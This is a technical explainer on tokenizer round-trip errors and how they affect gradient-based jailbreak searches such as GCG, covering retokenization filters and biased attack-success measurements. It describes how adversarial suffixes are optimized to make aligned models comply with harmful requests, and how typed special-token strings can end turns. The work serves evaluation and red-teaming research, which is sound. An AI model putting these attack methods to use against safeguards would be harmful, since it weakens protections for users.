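Some tokenizers have fewer tokens that aren't valid text on their own. Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma use byte fallback, in which the only such tokens are single bytes reserved for characters missing from the vocabulary. Gemma 3, for instance, needs three of them to encode the rare letter ꙮ. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 use byte-level vocabularies, where invalid tokens can also combine several bytes. Byte fallback doesn't prevent invalid sequences, however. Firestone and colleagues proved that any vocabulary with even one invalid token can produce them.

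The same problem affects programs that display a model's answer as the model generates it. Several decoded each token separately and showed garbled text where a character's bytes were split between tokens. The usual fix is to hold back text until its last character is complete.

### Normalization and clean-up

Some tokenizers alter text before encoding it. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent é either as one character or as an e followed by a combining accent. Qwen2.5's tokenizer applies a normalization called NFC, which replaces the pair with the single character. Decoding the tokens for e and the accent, then re-encoding the text, therefore produces one token for é. The text looks the same on screen, but its characters, token IDs and length have changed.

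A stricter normalization, NFKC, changes text visibly. *Morpheus* (2026), which introduces a tokenizer for Turkish, tested whether tokenizers could exactly reconstruct 5,000 lines of raw text. Byte-level BPE restored every line, while BPE and Unigram tokenizers with NFKC restored 98.7 percent. The failures included superscript ² changed to 2, an ellipsis character changed to three full stops, and runs of spaces reduced to one. Another tokenizer rewrote suffixes, so "saatlerde" ("at the hours") came back as "saatlarda", which isn't a Turkish word.

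Some encoders discard information that the decoder can't restore. If the encoder converts text to lowercase, "Cat" and "cat" get the same IDs, and the decoder can return only one of the two texts. Gastaldi and colleagues require an encoder to be injective, meaning that different texts always get different sequences. Encoders that lowercase text, strip accents, standardize spaces or replace every unfamiliar character with the same "unknown" token don't meet this condition.

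An encoder may also delete characters that its vocabulary lacks. *TokEval* includes three tokenizers, trained only on English, that silently drop 32 of the 256 possible bytes. A low rate of unknown tokens doesn't rule out deletions. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) describes an existing tokenizer that never returns an unknown token but deletes every occurrence of an Arabic letter found in common function words.

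Text can also change during decoding. Hugging Face's Transformers library has an optional clean-up step that changes "yes ." to "yes." by removing the space before the punctuation. Dong and Qin turned off this kind of clean-up so that their alternative tokenizations would decode to exactly the same text.

Whether text survives a round trip thus depends largely on settings outside the merge rules. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) adapts an OpenAI tokenizer to Indian languages and keeps its pre-tokenization and decoding settings. The adapted tokenizer reproduced all 1,000 test sentences byte for byte. In an audit by *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026), four of the listed tokenizers altered text, all of them from encoder or translation models. The audit left out Mistral-Large-3, whose tokenizer also altered text when loaded through Transformers.

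The canonical tokenization of some texts also depends on which program encodes them. Zhang and Cao compared a fast encoder with the standard one in 41.8 billion encodings of web documents and found 558 differences. Nearly all came from rare characters that the two programs handled according to different versions of Unicode.

### Vocabulary entries that no text produces

The encoder never produces some vocabulary entries, such as abc in the toy tokenizer that merges b + c first. Decoding and re-encoding abc gives a|bc, so the text is the same but one token has become two.

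Land and Bartolo looked for such entries in real tokenizers in *Fishing for Magikarp*, using the single-token test described earlier. They found several causes:

- OLMo's tokenizer has over 200 unreachable entries for combinations of spaces and line breaks, apparently because separate entries for runs of spaces take precedence.
- Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 unreachable emoji entries, which the developers added by hand.
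- Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral have byte tokens for ordinary Latin letters and punctuation, but the encoder always uses the regular token for the character.
- StableLM2 took over OpenAI's multi-digit entries but added a rule that splits numbers into digits, so the old entries should never appear.

The test doesn't apply to tokens that hold part of a character, because they have no text of their own to encode. Many of them do appear in canonical sequences. For example, the encoder returns the token for the bytes E0 A4 whenever it encodes अ. But tokens for the bytes F5 to FF never appear, because valid UTF-8 text doesn't contain those bytes.

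An entry can also pass the test by itself but fail when certain text precedes it. The cl100k_base tokenizer has an entry for "$PostalCodesNL" and returns it when it encodes that string alone. If a space precedes the string, the pre-tokenizer groups the space with the dollar sign, so the encoder cannot return the entry.

Command R's unreachable emoji tokens were clearly untrained, but many of OLMo's unreachable tokens seem to have appeared in its training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in the tokenizer library between versions. A token that current software can't produce from text may therefore have a well-trained vector, and anyone who can input token IDs directly can use it.

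### Special tokens

Special tokens have a written form, but software doesn't always convert it back to the same ID. Suppose the toy tokenizer has an end-of-turn token with ID 6, written as "cab". Real special tokens have much less common written forms, but "cab" shows the possible outcomes:

- If the decoder writes "cab" and the encoder recognizes it as special, ID 6 comes back unchanged.
- If the encoder treats "cab" as ordinary text, it returns c|ab, with IDs 2 and 3. The text stays the same, but the sequence is longer.
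- If the decoder leaves out special tokens, ID 6 disappears. The sequence with a, ID 6 and bc then decodes to "abc" and returns as the single token abc.

Ordinary tokens can also become a special token. The tokens c|ab decode to "cab", which an encoder that recognizes special tokens converts to ID 6. A user could then end a turn by typing "cab", so many systems escape or remove such strings. Escaping also changes the text, because it adds characters.

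Leaving out special tokens during decoding also gives each text an infinite number of possible token sequences, which follows from a result of Gastaldi and colleagues. If every token contributes at least one character, a sequence can't have more tokens than its text has characters, so the number of sequences for each text is finite. But if decoding erases even one kind of token, someone can insert any number of copies of it without changing the text.

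Configuration errors can also change the token sequence. Gemma and Yi had special tokens for HTML tags, but their pre-tokenizers split the tags before the encoder could recognize them. Google's Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for the byte F1 and encodes it as the end-of-text token, even though the text doesn't contain that token's written form.

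Templates can also remove special markers. He and colleagues found that when Qwen's template assembles a later request, it can drop the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The model then receives a different sequence from the one it generated, even if everything else is unchanged.

### Why one pass usually repairs a sequence

The table gives one example of each cause:

| Cause | Original tokens | Tokens after re-encoding | What changes |
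|---|---|---|---|
| Merge inside the sequence | a, bc (toy) | abc | IDs, length |
| Merge across a boundary | prompt a, suffix bc (toy) | abc | IDs, length |
| Whitespace | "the", " ", "cat" (GPT-2) | "the", " cat" | IDs, length |
| Part of a character | E0 A4 (cl100k_base) | one or more tokens for � | text, IDs, sometimes length |
| Normalization | e, combining accent (Qwen2.5) | é | text, IDs, length |
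| Entry that no text produces | abc (toy, with b + c first) | a, bc | IDs, length |
| Special token read as plain text | ID 6, written "cab" (toy) | c, ab | IDs, length |

With an exact tokenizer, one that preserves every text through encoding and decoding, re-encoding twice gives the same result as re-encoding once. Let R(T) = encode(decode(T)) stand for one pass, and let s = decode(T) be the text of the original sequence. Then:

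1. R(T) = encode(s), by the definition of R.
2. decode(R(T)) = decode(encode(s)) = s, because the tokenizer is exact.
3. R(R(T)) = encode(decode(R(T))) = encode(s) = R(T).

Decoding and re-encoding any token sequence once produces a sequence that another round trip leaves unchanged. This has to be done on the whole sequence, including the prompt and the template. Afterwards, a single token may span the boundary between the prompt and the suffix.

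Ghosh and Jyothi include exactness in their definition of a tokenizer, which requires that encoding a string and decoding the result return the same string. Not all causes of round-trip changes are compatible with this requirement. Merges and unreachable vocabulary entries are compatible because they don't change the text, and so is Llama 2's extra space because the decoder removes it. Partial characters are also compatible, provided the vocabulary can encode �. The first decoding corrupts them before there is a string to encode, so one round trip gives a token sequence that has the wrong text but doesn't change in further round trips.

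Normalization and trimming can make decode(encode(s)) differ from s, but one pass of decoding and re-encoding is often still enough to reach a stable token sequence. If the encoder first replaces s with norm(s), and the rest of the tokenizer preserves normalized text, the first pass gives a sequence that decodes to norm(s). Encoding that text normalizes it again, but NFC and NFKC leave already normalized text unchanged, so the IDs stay the same. Trimming a message that has already been trimmed also has no effect.

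A token sequence may need to be decoded and re-encoded twice before it stops changing, because some decoders clean up the text. Suppose a sequence spells "yes", two spaces and a full stop, and the decoder deletes one space before each full stop. The first pass leaves one space and the second removes it, so the two passes give different token IDs.

Special tokens can change the sequence if the decoder erases them, the system escapes their written forms, or the encoder adds them automatically. Many encoders put a start-of-text token before every text. If the decoder writes this token out and the encoder recognizes its written form, each pass adds another copy, so the sequence never stabilizes. Turning off the automatic start token during re-encoding prevents this.

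## How token search produces unreachable sequences, and how filters remove them

Language models rarely write token sequences that fail the round trip, but attacks that search over token IDs often propose them. The best-known such attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG changes one token of an adversarial suffix at a time, and its calculations don't depend on whether the tokenizer could produce the result. Most implementations therefore add a filter, but these filters differ in which unreachable sequences they catch.

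### How GCG improves a suffix

GCG needs a request, a starting suffix and a target, which is usually the opening of an answer that complies, such as "Sure, here is". It looks for a suffix that makes the target likely. If x stands for the tokens before the suffix S, and y1 to ym for the tokens of the target, the loss is

L(S) = −log P(y1 | x, S) − log P(y2 | x, S, y1) − … − log P(ym | x, S, y1, …, ym−1)

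The formula leaves out the template tokens between the suffix and the answer. If the model gives each of three target tokens a probability of 1/2, the loss is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1. If the model is certain to produce the target, the loss is 0. But a low loss doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a case where Google's Gemma 1.1 was more than 60 percent likely to begin its answer with the target but then continued harmlessly.

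Each step of the search has five parts:

1. **Gradient.** GCG writes each suffix token as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's ID. In the toy tokenizer, c becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The model multiplies this row by its table of token vectors, and the multiplication also works for fractions, so GCG can calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in any entry. The result is a number g(i, v) for every position i and vocabulary entry v. Replacing token u with v at position i should change the loss by roughly g(i, v) − g(i, u).
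2. **Shortlist.** At a given position, g(i, u) is the same for every replacement, so GCG keeps the k entries with the lowest g(i, v). In Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a compact implementation of the algorithm, k is 256 by default.
3. **Sampling.** GCG draws a batch of candidates, usually 512, and each candidate differs from the current suffix by one swap. Geisler and colleagues used the version in HarmBench, a benchmark that includes attack code. It goes through the positions in turn and picks a random entry from each position's shortlist.
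4. **Evaluation.** GCG runs the model on the candidates and computes their exact losses. The gradient only describes small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one.
5. **Update.** The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the next suffix. Geisler and colleagues note that its loss can be higher than that of the suffix it replaces.

A suffix of 20 tokens has 20 × 256 = 5,120 shortlisted swaps, so 512 candidates cover at most a tenth of them, with 25 or 26 candidates at each position. Evaluating the candidates takes most of the time. On Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues measured about 1.3 seconds per step, with 0.1 seconds for the gradient and 1.2 for the evaluation. *SmoothLLM* (2023), which proposes a defence against such attacks, reports that one suffix takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 model queries, or roughly 90 minutes on one data-centre processor.

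### Where the search leaves text

Suppose the current suffix in the toy tokenizer is a|c, which is canonical. Each of its two tokens has five possible replacements, so there are ten candidates:

| Swap | Candidate | After re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| c → a | a, a | unchanged |
| c → b | a, b | ab |
| c → ab | a, ab | unchanged |
| c → abc | a, abc | unchanged |
| c → bc | a, bc | abc |
| a → b | b, c | bc |
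| a → c | c, c | unchanged |
| a → ab | ab, c | abc |
| a → abc | abc, c | unchanged |
| a → bc | bc, c | unchanged |

Suppose a|c has a loss of 2.0 and a|bc has the lowest loss of the ten, 1.4. GCG without a filter chooses a|bc. If the attacker can submit only text, the model receives the shorter sequence abc instead. The search never evaluated the loss of abc, which could be, for example, 1.2 or 2.5.

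The loss doesn't penalize unreachable candidates, because it doesn't include the probability of the suffix itself. The gradient doesn't penalize them either, because it comes from the loss. A search that picks replacements at random instead of using a gradient would also produce unreachable sequences.

Excluding tokens with non-ASCII characters is a common restriction that removes some causes of unreachable sequences. ASCII is the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so the restriction rules out combining accents, emoji and tokens that hold part of a character. Gray Swan AI applies it by default, and Geisler and colleagues applied it to every attack they ran. It doesn't prevent merges or problems with spaces, which also occur in ASCII text.

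### What the filters compare

A round-trip filter decodes each candidate, encodes the text again and discards the candidate if the result differs. Filters vary in how much of the sequence they re-encode and in what they compare:

- A length filter re-encodes the suffix alone and checks that it has the same number of tokens.
- A suffix filter re-encodes the suffix alone and checks that it has the same IDs.
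- A conversation filter re-encodes everything the model will receive, including the request and the template, and checks that all IDs are the same.

The table applies them to four cases:

| Text before the suffix | Suffix tokens | Suffix in the full encoding | Length filter | Suffix filter | Conversation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (toy) | a, bc | abc | reject | reject | reject |
| a line break | h, aving | hav, ing | keep | reject | reject |
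| a (toy) | bc | merges into abc | keep | keep | reject |
| an opening bracket (Llama 2) | cat | cat | keep | reject | keep |

The sequence h|aving passes the length filter because it re-encodes to hav|ing, which also has two tokens. This does no harm if the program evaluates the re-encoded IDs instead of the sampled ones. It then computes the loss on a sequence that the encoder can produce, at least when the suffix stands alone, and the equal lengths keep the positions aligned. If the program evaluates h|aving itself, it can select a suffix that no text encodes to.

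The last row shows that a filter can also reject a sequence that a user could have typed. Llama 2's tokenizer adds an initial space, so when the suffix filter re-encodes "cat" on its own, it gets " cat" and rejects the sequence. After an opening bracket, however, the encoder can return "cat" without the space, provided that the bracket and the word stay separate tokens.

According to *AdversariaLLM*, earlier attack code from Zou and colleagues, HarmBench and the evaluation framework PandaGuard checks the suffix in isolation. Geisler and colleagues describe HarmBench's test as a comparison of token IDs, which is stricter than a length filter. Gray Swan AI also documents an ID comparison, which is on by default and keeps only candidates that are unchanged after retokenization.

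*AdversariaLLM* itself uses a conversation filter. The strictest form of this test starts from what the user can type. Let U be the tokens of the user's message, and let A and B be the template's tokens before and after it. The sequence is reachable if

encode(template(decode(U))) = A, U, B

The left side describes what the deployed system does with the user's text. If the tokenizer is exact and the template only adds fixed text, no other message could produce the same sequence, so the test never rejects a reachable sequence.

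Applying the template matters because it may change the message as well as add text around it. Llama 3.1's template, for example, trims whitespace from the ends of messages. If a user's message ends with a space token, a filter that only decodes and re-encodes the finished sequence can find the IDs unchanged, even though the deployed system would have removed the space.

Even this test is only as accurate as the template it uses. *AdversariaLLM* reports that some model implementations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, come with templates that differ from the developers' own. A template that includes the current date also produces a different sequence each day. The toolbox stores every token ID the model received at each step so that researchers can detect such differences later. An attacker who targets a hosted model may not know its system message or exact template.

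### Encoding the prompt and the suffix separately

A suffix filter is sufficient only if encoding the prompt and the suffix separately gives the same IDs as encoding them together. *SmoothLLM* makes this assumption explicitly in its mathematical description of GCG. With G for the request and S for the suffix, it writes

encode(G followed by S) = encode(G), encode(S)

and gives no conditions for it. The earlier example of the prompt "a" and the suffix "bc" violates the equation. The same description treats decoding as the inverse of encoding, which isn't true of the ID round trip that a token search depends on.

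The assumption holds when the pre-tokenizer always splits the text at the join. A program might try to ensure this by putting a space before the suffix, but the result then depends on where the program cuts the text. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg* adds a space and the starting suffix to the request, applies the chat template, and cuts the resulting text where the suffix begins. The text before the cut, which it encodes separately, ends with the space, so if the suffix begins with "cat", separate encoding usually does not produce the single token " cat".

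Separate encoding also saves computation. All 512 candidates share the same tokens before the suffix, so a program can process those once and store the intermediate results. Both HarmBench and nanoGCG do this. The stored results are valid only if those tokens stay the same. If a new first token in the suffix merges with the end of the request, the stored result for the last token is wrong for that candidate.

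The number of joins where merges can occur depends on where the optimized string goes. At the end of a user's message, it sits between the request and the template, and many templates continue with a special token, which blocks merges. Gray Swan AI also lets users put the string in the middle of a message, where ordinary text on both sides allows merges at both joins.

Changing one segment at a time requires identifying which tokens belong to the request, the suffix and the template. *AdversariaLLM* therefore includes functions that encode the whole conversation and then split the tokens into these segments, accounting for merges.

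### Why a bad join persists

GCG changes one token per step, so an unreachable suffix usually produces more unreachable suffixes. Suppose the first token of a 20-token suffix merges with the end of the request. Only candidates that replace this token can fix the bad join, and a batch of 512 has just 25 or 26 of them. A filter that checks only the suffix can't detect the bad join, so the search may continue for hundreds of steps with a sequence that no user can submit.

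Checking the final suffix would reveal the failure, but only after the search has spent steps on unreachable sequences. Applying a conversation filter at every step prevents this. If the starting sequence is reachable and the filter admits only reachable candidates, every later suffix is also reachable.

This guarantee fails if the program makes exceptions. Geisler and colleagues report that GCG discards candidates that change in the round trip, but keeps them all if every candidate changes. The search then continues with a suffix that failed the filter.

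When every candidate in a batch fails, the cause is more likely to be a defect in the current suffix than chance. If each candidate had a 56.4 percent chance of failing, as in the counts below, and the failures were independent, all 512 would fail with a probability of about 10^−127. In the toy tokenizer, a|b|a|b contains two separate pairs that merge, and no single swap can repair both. Every candidate then fails, and under the exception GCG selects the one with the lowest loss.

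Encoding the starting suffix from text avoids such defects at the start of the search. The default in nanoGCG is a string of twenty x's separated by spaces. Keeping one ID for each x but deleting the spaces could create many defects, because tokenizers often have single tokens for repeated letters. If every candidate in a later batch fails, a program can keep the current suffix and draw new candidates, which preserves reachability but uses up a step.

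### How many candidates fail

*AdversariaLLM* compared its conversation filter with nanoGCG's filter on 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. The conversation filter rejected 56.4 percent of them and nanoGCG's rejected 54.7 percent, so under either filter a single GCG swap is more likely than not to produce a sequence that fails.

Nearly all of these failures occur within the suffix, where the older filter also catches them. The filters differ by 1.7 percentage points, which the paper rounds to 2 percent. That is about 12,750 candidates, or 3.8 percent of those that nanoGCG's filter let through. This is a net difference, because a suffix filter can also reject reachable sequences, such as "cat" after a bracket.

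The stricter filter affected 94 percent of the runs. The share that would have ended with an unreachable suffix without it could be lower, because a rejected candidate matters only if the search would have selected it. *AdversariaLLM* attributes higher attack success to this filter and other tokenization corrections together, so its results don't isolate the filter's contribution.

The counts come to 250 candidates per run, less than half of what nanoGCG samples in a single step by default. They must therefore cover only some of the candidates or come from runs with unusual settings, and the paper doesn't explain which. It also gives one average over all runs and no figures for individual tokenizers, although the rate should depend on the vocabulary and the pre-tokenization pattern.

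The paper also reports a maximum of 15 percent, but describes it in two ways. According to the main text, in some cases up to 15 percent of the candidates that passed existing filters were unreachable. According to the appendix, the new filter removed up to 15 percent more candidates than existing implementations. At nanoGCG's average rejection rate, 280 candidates in a batch of 512 fail and 232 pass. The main text's description would then mean up to 35 further rejections. The appendix's description would mean up to 42 if the figure is 15 percent of the 280 rejections, or up to 77 if it is 15 percentage points of the whole batch.

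### What rejection costs the attacker

At a rejection rate of 56.4 percent, about 223 of 512 candidates pass the filter. If reachability is independent of the loss, the candidate with the lowest loss passes 44 percent of the time. In the other cases, GCG has to use a candidate with a higher loss.

The effect on running time depends on what the program does with the empty places in the batch:

- It can evaluate only the 223 survivors. If the time is proportional to the number of candidates, the evaluation in Geisler and colleagues' setup falls from 1.2 to about 0.5 seconds per step.
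- It can fill the places with copies of surviving candidates. This keeps the batch size constant but makes the model repeat calculations without learning anything new.
- It can continue sampling until 512 candidates survive, which takes about 512 / 0.436 = 1,174 samples on average. Encoding a short text is cheap compared with running the model, so the extra samples add little to the cost.

These choices also affect comparisons between attacks. *SmoothLLM* multiplies batch size by steps to get 256,000 queries, but at this rejection rate only about 112,000 of them would be for sequences that passed the filter. *AdversariaLLM* records model queries, elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations separately, because an attack can look efficient by one measure and inefficient by another.

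Swapping several tokens at once should raise the rejection rate. nanoGCG changes one position per candidate by default, but users can raise that number. If 45.3 percent of single swaps pass its filter and two swaps in different parts of the suffix fail independently, about 21 percent of double swaps would pass.

### Re-encoding candidates instead of rejecting them

A search can also repair a candidate by decoding and re-encoding it, then computing the loss on the result. Geisler and colleagues do this in projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that optimizes weighted mixtures of tokens. At each step, PGD takes the token with the greatest weight at every position. Like GCG's candidates, the resulting ID sequence may be one that the tokenizer never produces, so PGD decodes and re-encodes it before computing the loss. This ensures that the loss is computed on a sequence the tokenizer produces,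 but accounting for merges with the surrounding text still requires re-encoding the whole conversation.

For GCG, this method would keep every candidate, but the gradient would predict the outcome less accurately. The gradient estimates the effect of replacing c with bc in a|c, whereas the program would evaluate abc, which differs from the original in both content and length. Several candidates can also become the same sequence, which leaves fewer distinct sequences in the batch. For example, both a|bc and ab|c become abc.

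Changes in length cause practical problems too. A 20-token suffix may become 18 or 21 tokens after re-encoding, which changes the number of positions in the next step. A batch with unequal lengths needs padding, and *AdversariaLLM* found that padding can alter the results. When Llama 3.1 8B generated 256 tokens in batches of unequal prompts, the standard function matched the model's unbatched output only 19 percent of the time. A corrected function raised this to 71 percent. These figures are for generation, not loss calculations, but they show why a fixed length is convenient.

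### Checking adjacent pairs

A search can avoid non-canonical candidates before it samples them. Vieira and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, reduces the canonicality of a BPE sequence to its pairs of neighbouring tokens, provided that every vocabulary entry is canonical on its own. The toy tokenizer meets this condition. Its six tokens form 36 ordered pairs, and only four of these are non-canonical:

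a|b, a|bc, b|c, ab|c

The four failures in the table of swaps are exactly these pairs. For longer suffixes, the theorem means that a swap at position i can affect only the pairs (i − 1, i) and (i, i + 1), so if the sequence was canonical before, checking these two pairs is enough. Suppose the search is replacing the second c in the suffix c|a|c|b. The new token must fit between a and b. The entries b and bc conflict with the a before them, and a conflicts with the b after it. Only ab and abc remain, and the search can choose either without re-encoding.

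A program could remove conflicting entries from each shortlist before sampling, and all 512 candidates would then be canonical. With two neighbours at each of 20 positions and 256 shortlisted entries, this takes at most 2 × 20 × 256 = 10,240 pair checks per step, including the pairs where the 20 tokens meet the request and the template. The program only has to test the pairs that come up, so it doesn't need a complete table, which would hold 10 billion pairs for a vocabulary of 100,000 entries. If a candidate changes two neighbouring tokens, the program also has to test the new tokens against each other.

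The theorem's conditions limit its use with real tokenizers. Some vocabularies contain entries that no text produces, such as Command R's unreachable emoji, and these violate the theorem's condition on single entries. A search should drop such entries anyway, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover a vocabulary that contains them.

Pre-tokenization is a more general obstacle because a pair can be encoded differently in context than alone. For example, a tokenizer might group digits in threes but have entries only for one- and two-digit numbers. It would split "1234" into 123 and 4, and might encode them as 12|3|4. The encoder returns this sequence, but a pair test would reject it because "34" alone becomes one token. It is safer to use pair checks to choose promising candidates quickly, then run a conversation filter on the one selected.

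Attacks that build a suffix from left to right can use a simpler rule: reject any token that forms a non-canonical pair with the token before it. Under the theorem's conditions, a canonical sequence contains only canonical pairs, so all of its prefixes are canonical too, and no later token can repair a sequence that contains a non-canonical pair. This justifies the method in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, which, at each step of generation, removes tokens that would make the sequence non-canonical. An attack using this rule would still have to check the last token against the template that follows.

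### Searching over text

A search that edits characters or words and encodes each new prompt from scratch never proposes an unreachable sequence, as long as it uses the deployed template. Such a search is difficult to combine with token gradients. *SmoothLLM* describes an attempt to average the gradients of several copies of a prompt with random character changes. The copies had different numbers of tokens, so their gradients had different dimensions, and the calculation failed within a few steps.

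The paper's solution is to make the random changes to tokens instead, which keeps the dimensions equal. But this attack is meant to approximate a defence that changes characters and then encodes the text. Random token replacements can create sequences that the encoder never returns, so the approximation includes inputs that the defended model would never receive.

Token gradients help an attacker, but a better objective can more than make up for their absence. Geisler and colleagues compared ways of proposing and selecting token swaps on Llama 3. With the same selection method, random swaps did worse than swaps chosen with a gradient. But random swaps beat standard GCG by a large margin when the researchers selected candidates with an objective that used a judge's scores of the model's actual answers. These random swaps still changed token IDs, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how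 well an equivalent search over text would work.

### Which attacks have this problem

*AdversariaLLM* implements attacks of several kinds, and they differ in whether they can end at an unreachable sequence:

| What the attack changes | Examples | Can it end at an unreachable sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | GCG, BEAST | Yes, without an adequate filter |
| Mixtures of tokens, converted to IDs | PGD with discrete output | Yes, unless it re-encodes the IDs |
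| The vectors given to the model | PGD on embeddings | Yes, and usually no token sequence matches the vectors |
| Characters or wording | Best-of-N, PAIR, Crescendo, prompts written by people | No, if the program encodes the full text normally |

BEAST builds fluent suffixes with beam search, which extends several partial sequences and keeps the most promising ones. It needs no gradient but still chooses token IDs. Best-of-N makes many small random changes to a prompt's text. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. Crescendo moves toward a harmful request over several turns of ordinary conversation.

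AmpleGCG can fall into more than one row, depending on how its output is submitted. It trains a model to generate suffixes like those that GCG finds. If the program decodes the generated suffix and submits it as text, the target model receives a canonical sequence. If the program passes on the generated IDs directly, the sequence may be unreachable, because any model can generate a non-canonical tokenization such as h|aving for "having".

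The software that runs a text-based attack can also introduce unreachable token sequences. If a program encodes the request, the suffix and the template separately and then joins the IDs, even a prompt written by a person can reach the model as a sequence that the deployed system would never produce.

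## How the mismatch biases measured attack success

A search that doesn't filter out unreachable token sequences can have two different success rates on the same requests. One is measured by running the token IDs the search found, and the other by decoding those IDs to text and letting the deployed system encode the text again. Either rate can be higher, because re-encoding can break an attack that worked or turn a failed attempt into a success.

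### Successes lost and gained

For the same requests, model and judge, a simple identity connects the two figures:

ASR on text = ASR on IDs − share lost + share gained

A lost request is one where the attack succeeds as IDs and fails as text. A gained request is the reverse. In an invented example with 100 requests, 60 attacks succeed as IDs, 18 of those fail as text, and 3 others succeed only as text:

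| | Succeeds as text | Fails as text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds as IDs | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Fails as IDs | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The ASR is 60 percent on IDs and 60 − 18 + 3 = 45 percent on text.

A request's outcome can differ between IDs and text only if its final sequence is unreachable. For all other requests, the model receives the same IDs both times, so it gives the same answer if it always picks the most probable next token. The two ASR figures therefore can't differ by more than the share of unreachable final sequences. Suppose an attack has an ASR of 60 percent on IDs, and 5 of its 100 final sequences are unreachable, including 4 successes. The ASR on text must then lie between 56 and 61 percent. Computing this range requires the tokenizer, the template and the stored results, but no new model runs.

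The unchanged sequences also provide a control. If some of them get different answers in the second run, the cause must be something other than retokenization, such as random sampling or the padding errors described earlier.

Small test sets make either figure imprecise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95 percent confidence interval from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. Running the same attacks both ways gives a more precise estimate of the difference. With L for the share lost, G for the share gained and n for the number of requests, its standard error is

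√((L + G − (L − G)²) / n)

In the invented example this is 4.3 percentage points, so the 15-point difference has a margin of about 8.5 points. If the two figures came from separate sets of 100 requests, the margin would be nearly 14 points.

### What inflates the figure

If an attacker can only submit text, scoring the optimized token IDs directly overstates the ASR whenever decoding and retokenizing them would lose more successes than it gains. Researchers can easily do this by accident, because the search program already has the IDs in memory and can pass them straight to the model.

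Checking only the suffix leaves a smaller error of the same kind, because the check misses merges between the suffix and the text around it. If the model complies with a sequence that would merge there, the ASR includes an attack that no user can submit. Beyer and colleagues add that nanoGCG and HarmBench often fail to exclude special tokens. A suffix containing one may also succeed only when entered as token IDs.

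The gap between ID-scored and text-scored ASR also depends on how successes are counted. Some researchers test the current prompt at every step of the search and count a request as broken if any of those prompts worked. When they score IDs, a single unreachable prompt among hundreds can turn a failure into a success. But scoring the same steps as text may keep requests that would be lost if only the final prompt were tested, because a request is lost only if all of its successful prompts fail after re-encoding and no other prompt starts to work. The gap for this cumulative ASR can therefore be larger or smaller than the gap for the final prompts.

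Omitting the chat template also means scoring sequences that a chat user can't submit. This may inflate the ASR if the model learned to refuse mainly in the chat format, but it could also lower it. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, removing only the system message lowered the cumulative ASR from 77 to 47 percent.

Removing the whole template can produce an ASR that gives little information about the attack. *ASCII Attack* (2026), which tests harmful requests presented as art criticism, reports that bypassing the template made models repeat themselves and that the judges scored the repetitive text.

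### What deflates the figure

An unfiltered search scored only on text tends to understate what a text-only attacker could achieve. The search optimizes sequences that change when the system encodes them as text and tokenizes them again, so the model receives input that the search did not optimize. In the invented example, the 45 percent correctly measures how well that search's output works as text, but a search restricted to reachable sequences might do better.

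Early stopping can add to this. Some programs end a search once the loss falls below a threshold or the judge accepts an answer. If the stopping rule uses the token IDs, the search can stop at an unreachable sequence that no longer works when its text is re-encoded. A program that tested the re-encoded text would continue and might find a working prompt a few steps later.

Filtering can also reduce the ASR when the number of sampled candidates is fixed and the program doesn't replace the ones it rejects. The filtered attack then evaluates fewer candidates than an unfiltered attack with the same budget, which accounts for part of any difference between their success rates.

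Whitespace errors weaken the search. Beyer and colleagues explain that models strongly expect whitespace tokens at certain positions, such as after a control token. Suppose a model begins its answers with a single-space token 99 percent of the time, but the attack's target starts directly with "Sure". "Sure" then has a probability of at most 1 percent, so it adds at least −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. The search has to make the model stop producing the space before it can make much progress on anything else. If the target includes the space, the space adds only about 0.01 to the loss.

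This error is hard to notice because decoding often removes the whitespace, so the answer looks the same on screen. The identity above can't reveal it either, because it compares two ways of scoring one search, and a misaligned target lowers both scores. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the model's answers with the target token by token.

End-of-turn errors, which *AdversariaLLM* lists among its corrections, are another cause. If the program puts the wrong marker after the user's message, the search optimizes the suffix for a format the deployed system never uses, and the suffix may work less well in the correct one.

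The same defect can raise one study's ASR and lower another's. A filter that checks only the suffix can let through token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce from text. A program that scores IDs can count these as successes, while one that scores text has wasted part of its search on them. HarmBench evaluates attacks in three stages: creating the attack prompts, generating the model's answers and judging those answers. If the prompts pass from the first stage to the second as text, the result is an ASR on text, even when the search worked on IDs.

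### A larger set of inputs and a limited search

With unlimited search, an attacker who can submit any token IDs does at least as well as one who can submit only text. Let X be the set of all ID sequences up to some length, and X* the subset that the deployed system can produce from text. If f(x) is 1 when sequence x makes the model comply with a given request and 0 otherwise, then

the maximum of f over X* ≤ the maximum of f over X

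This holds because every sequence in X* also belongs to X, so if some text works, its token IDs work too. Averaging over requests gives the same inequality for the best possible ASRs.

A search with a limited budget may not follow this order. Suppose the full set has 100 sequences, of which 10 work, and only 10 of the 100 are reachable, of which 3 work. An attacker who tries five different sequences at random finds a working one 92 percent of the time among the reachable sequences, but only 42 percent of the time in the full set. GCG doesn't choose at random, but it also examines only a tiny part of its search space, so adding sequences can make good ones harder to find.

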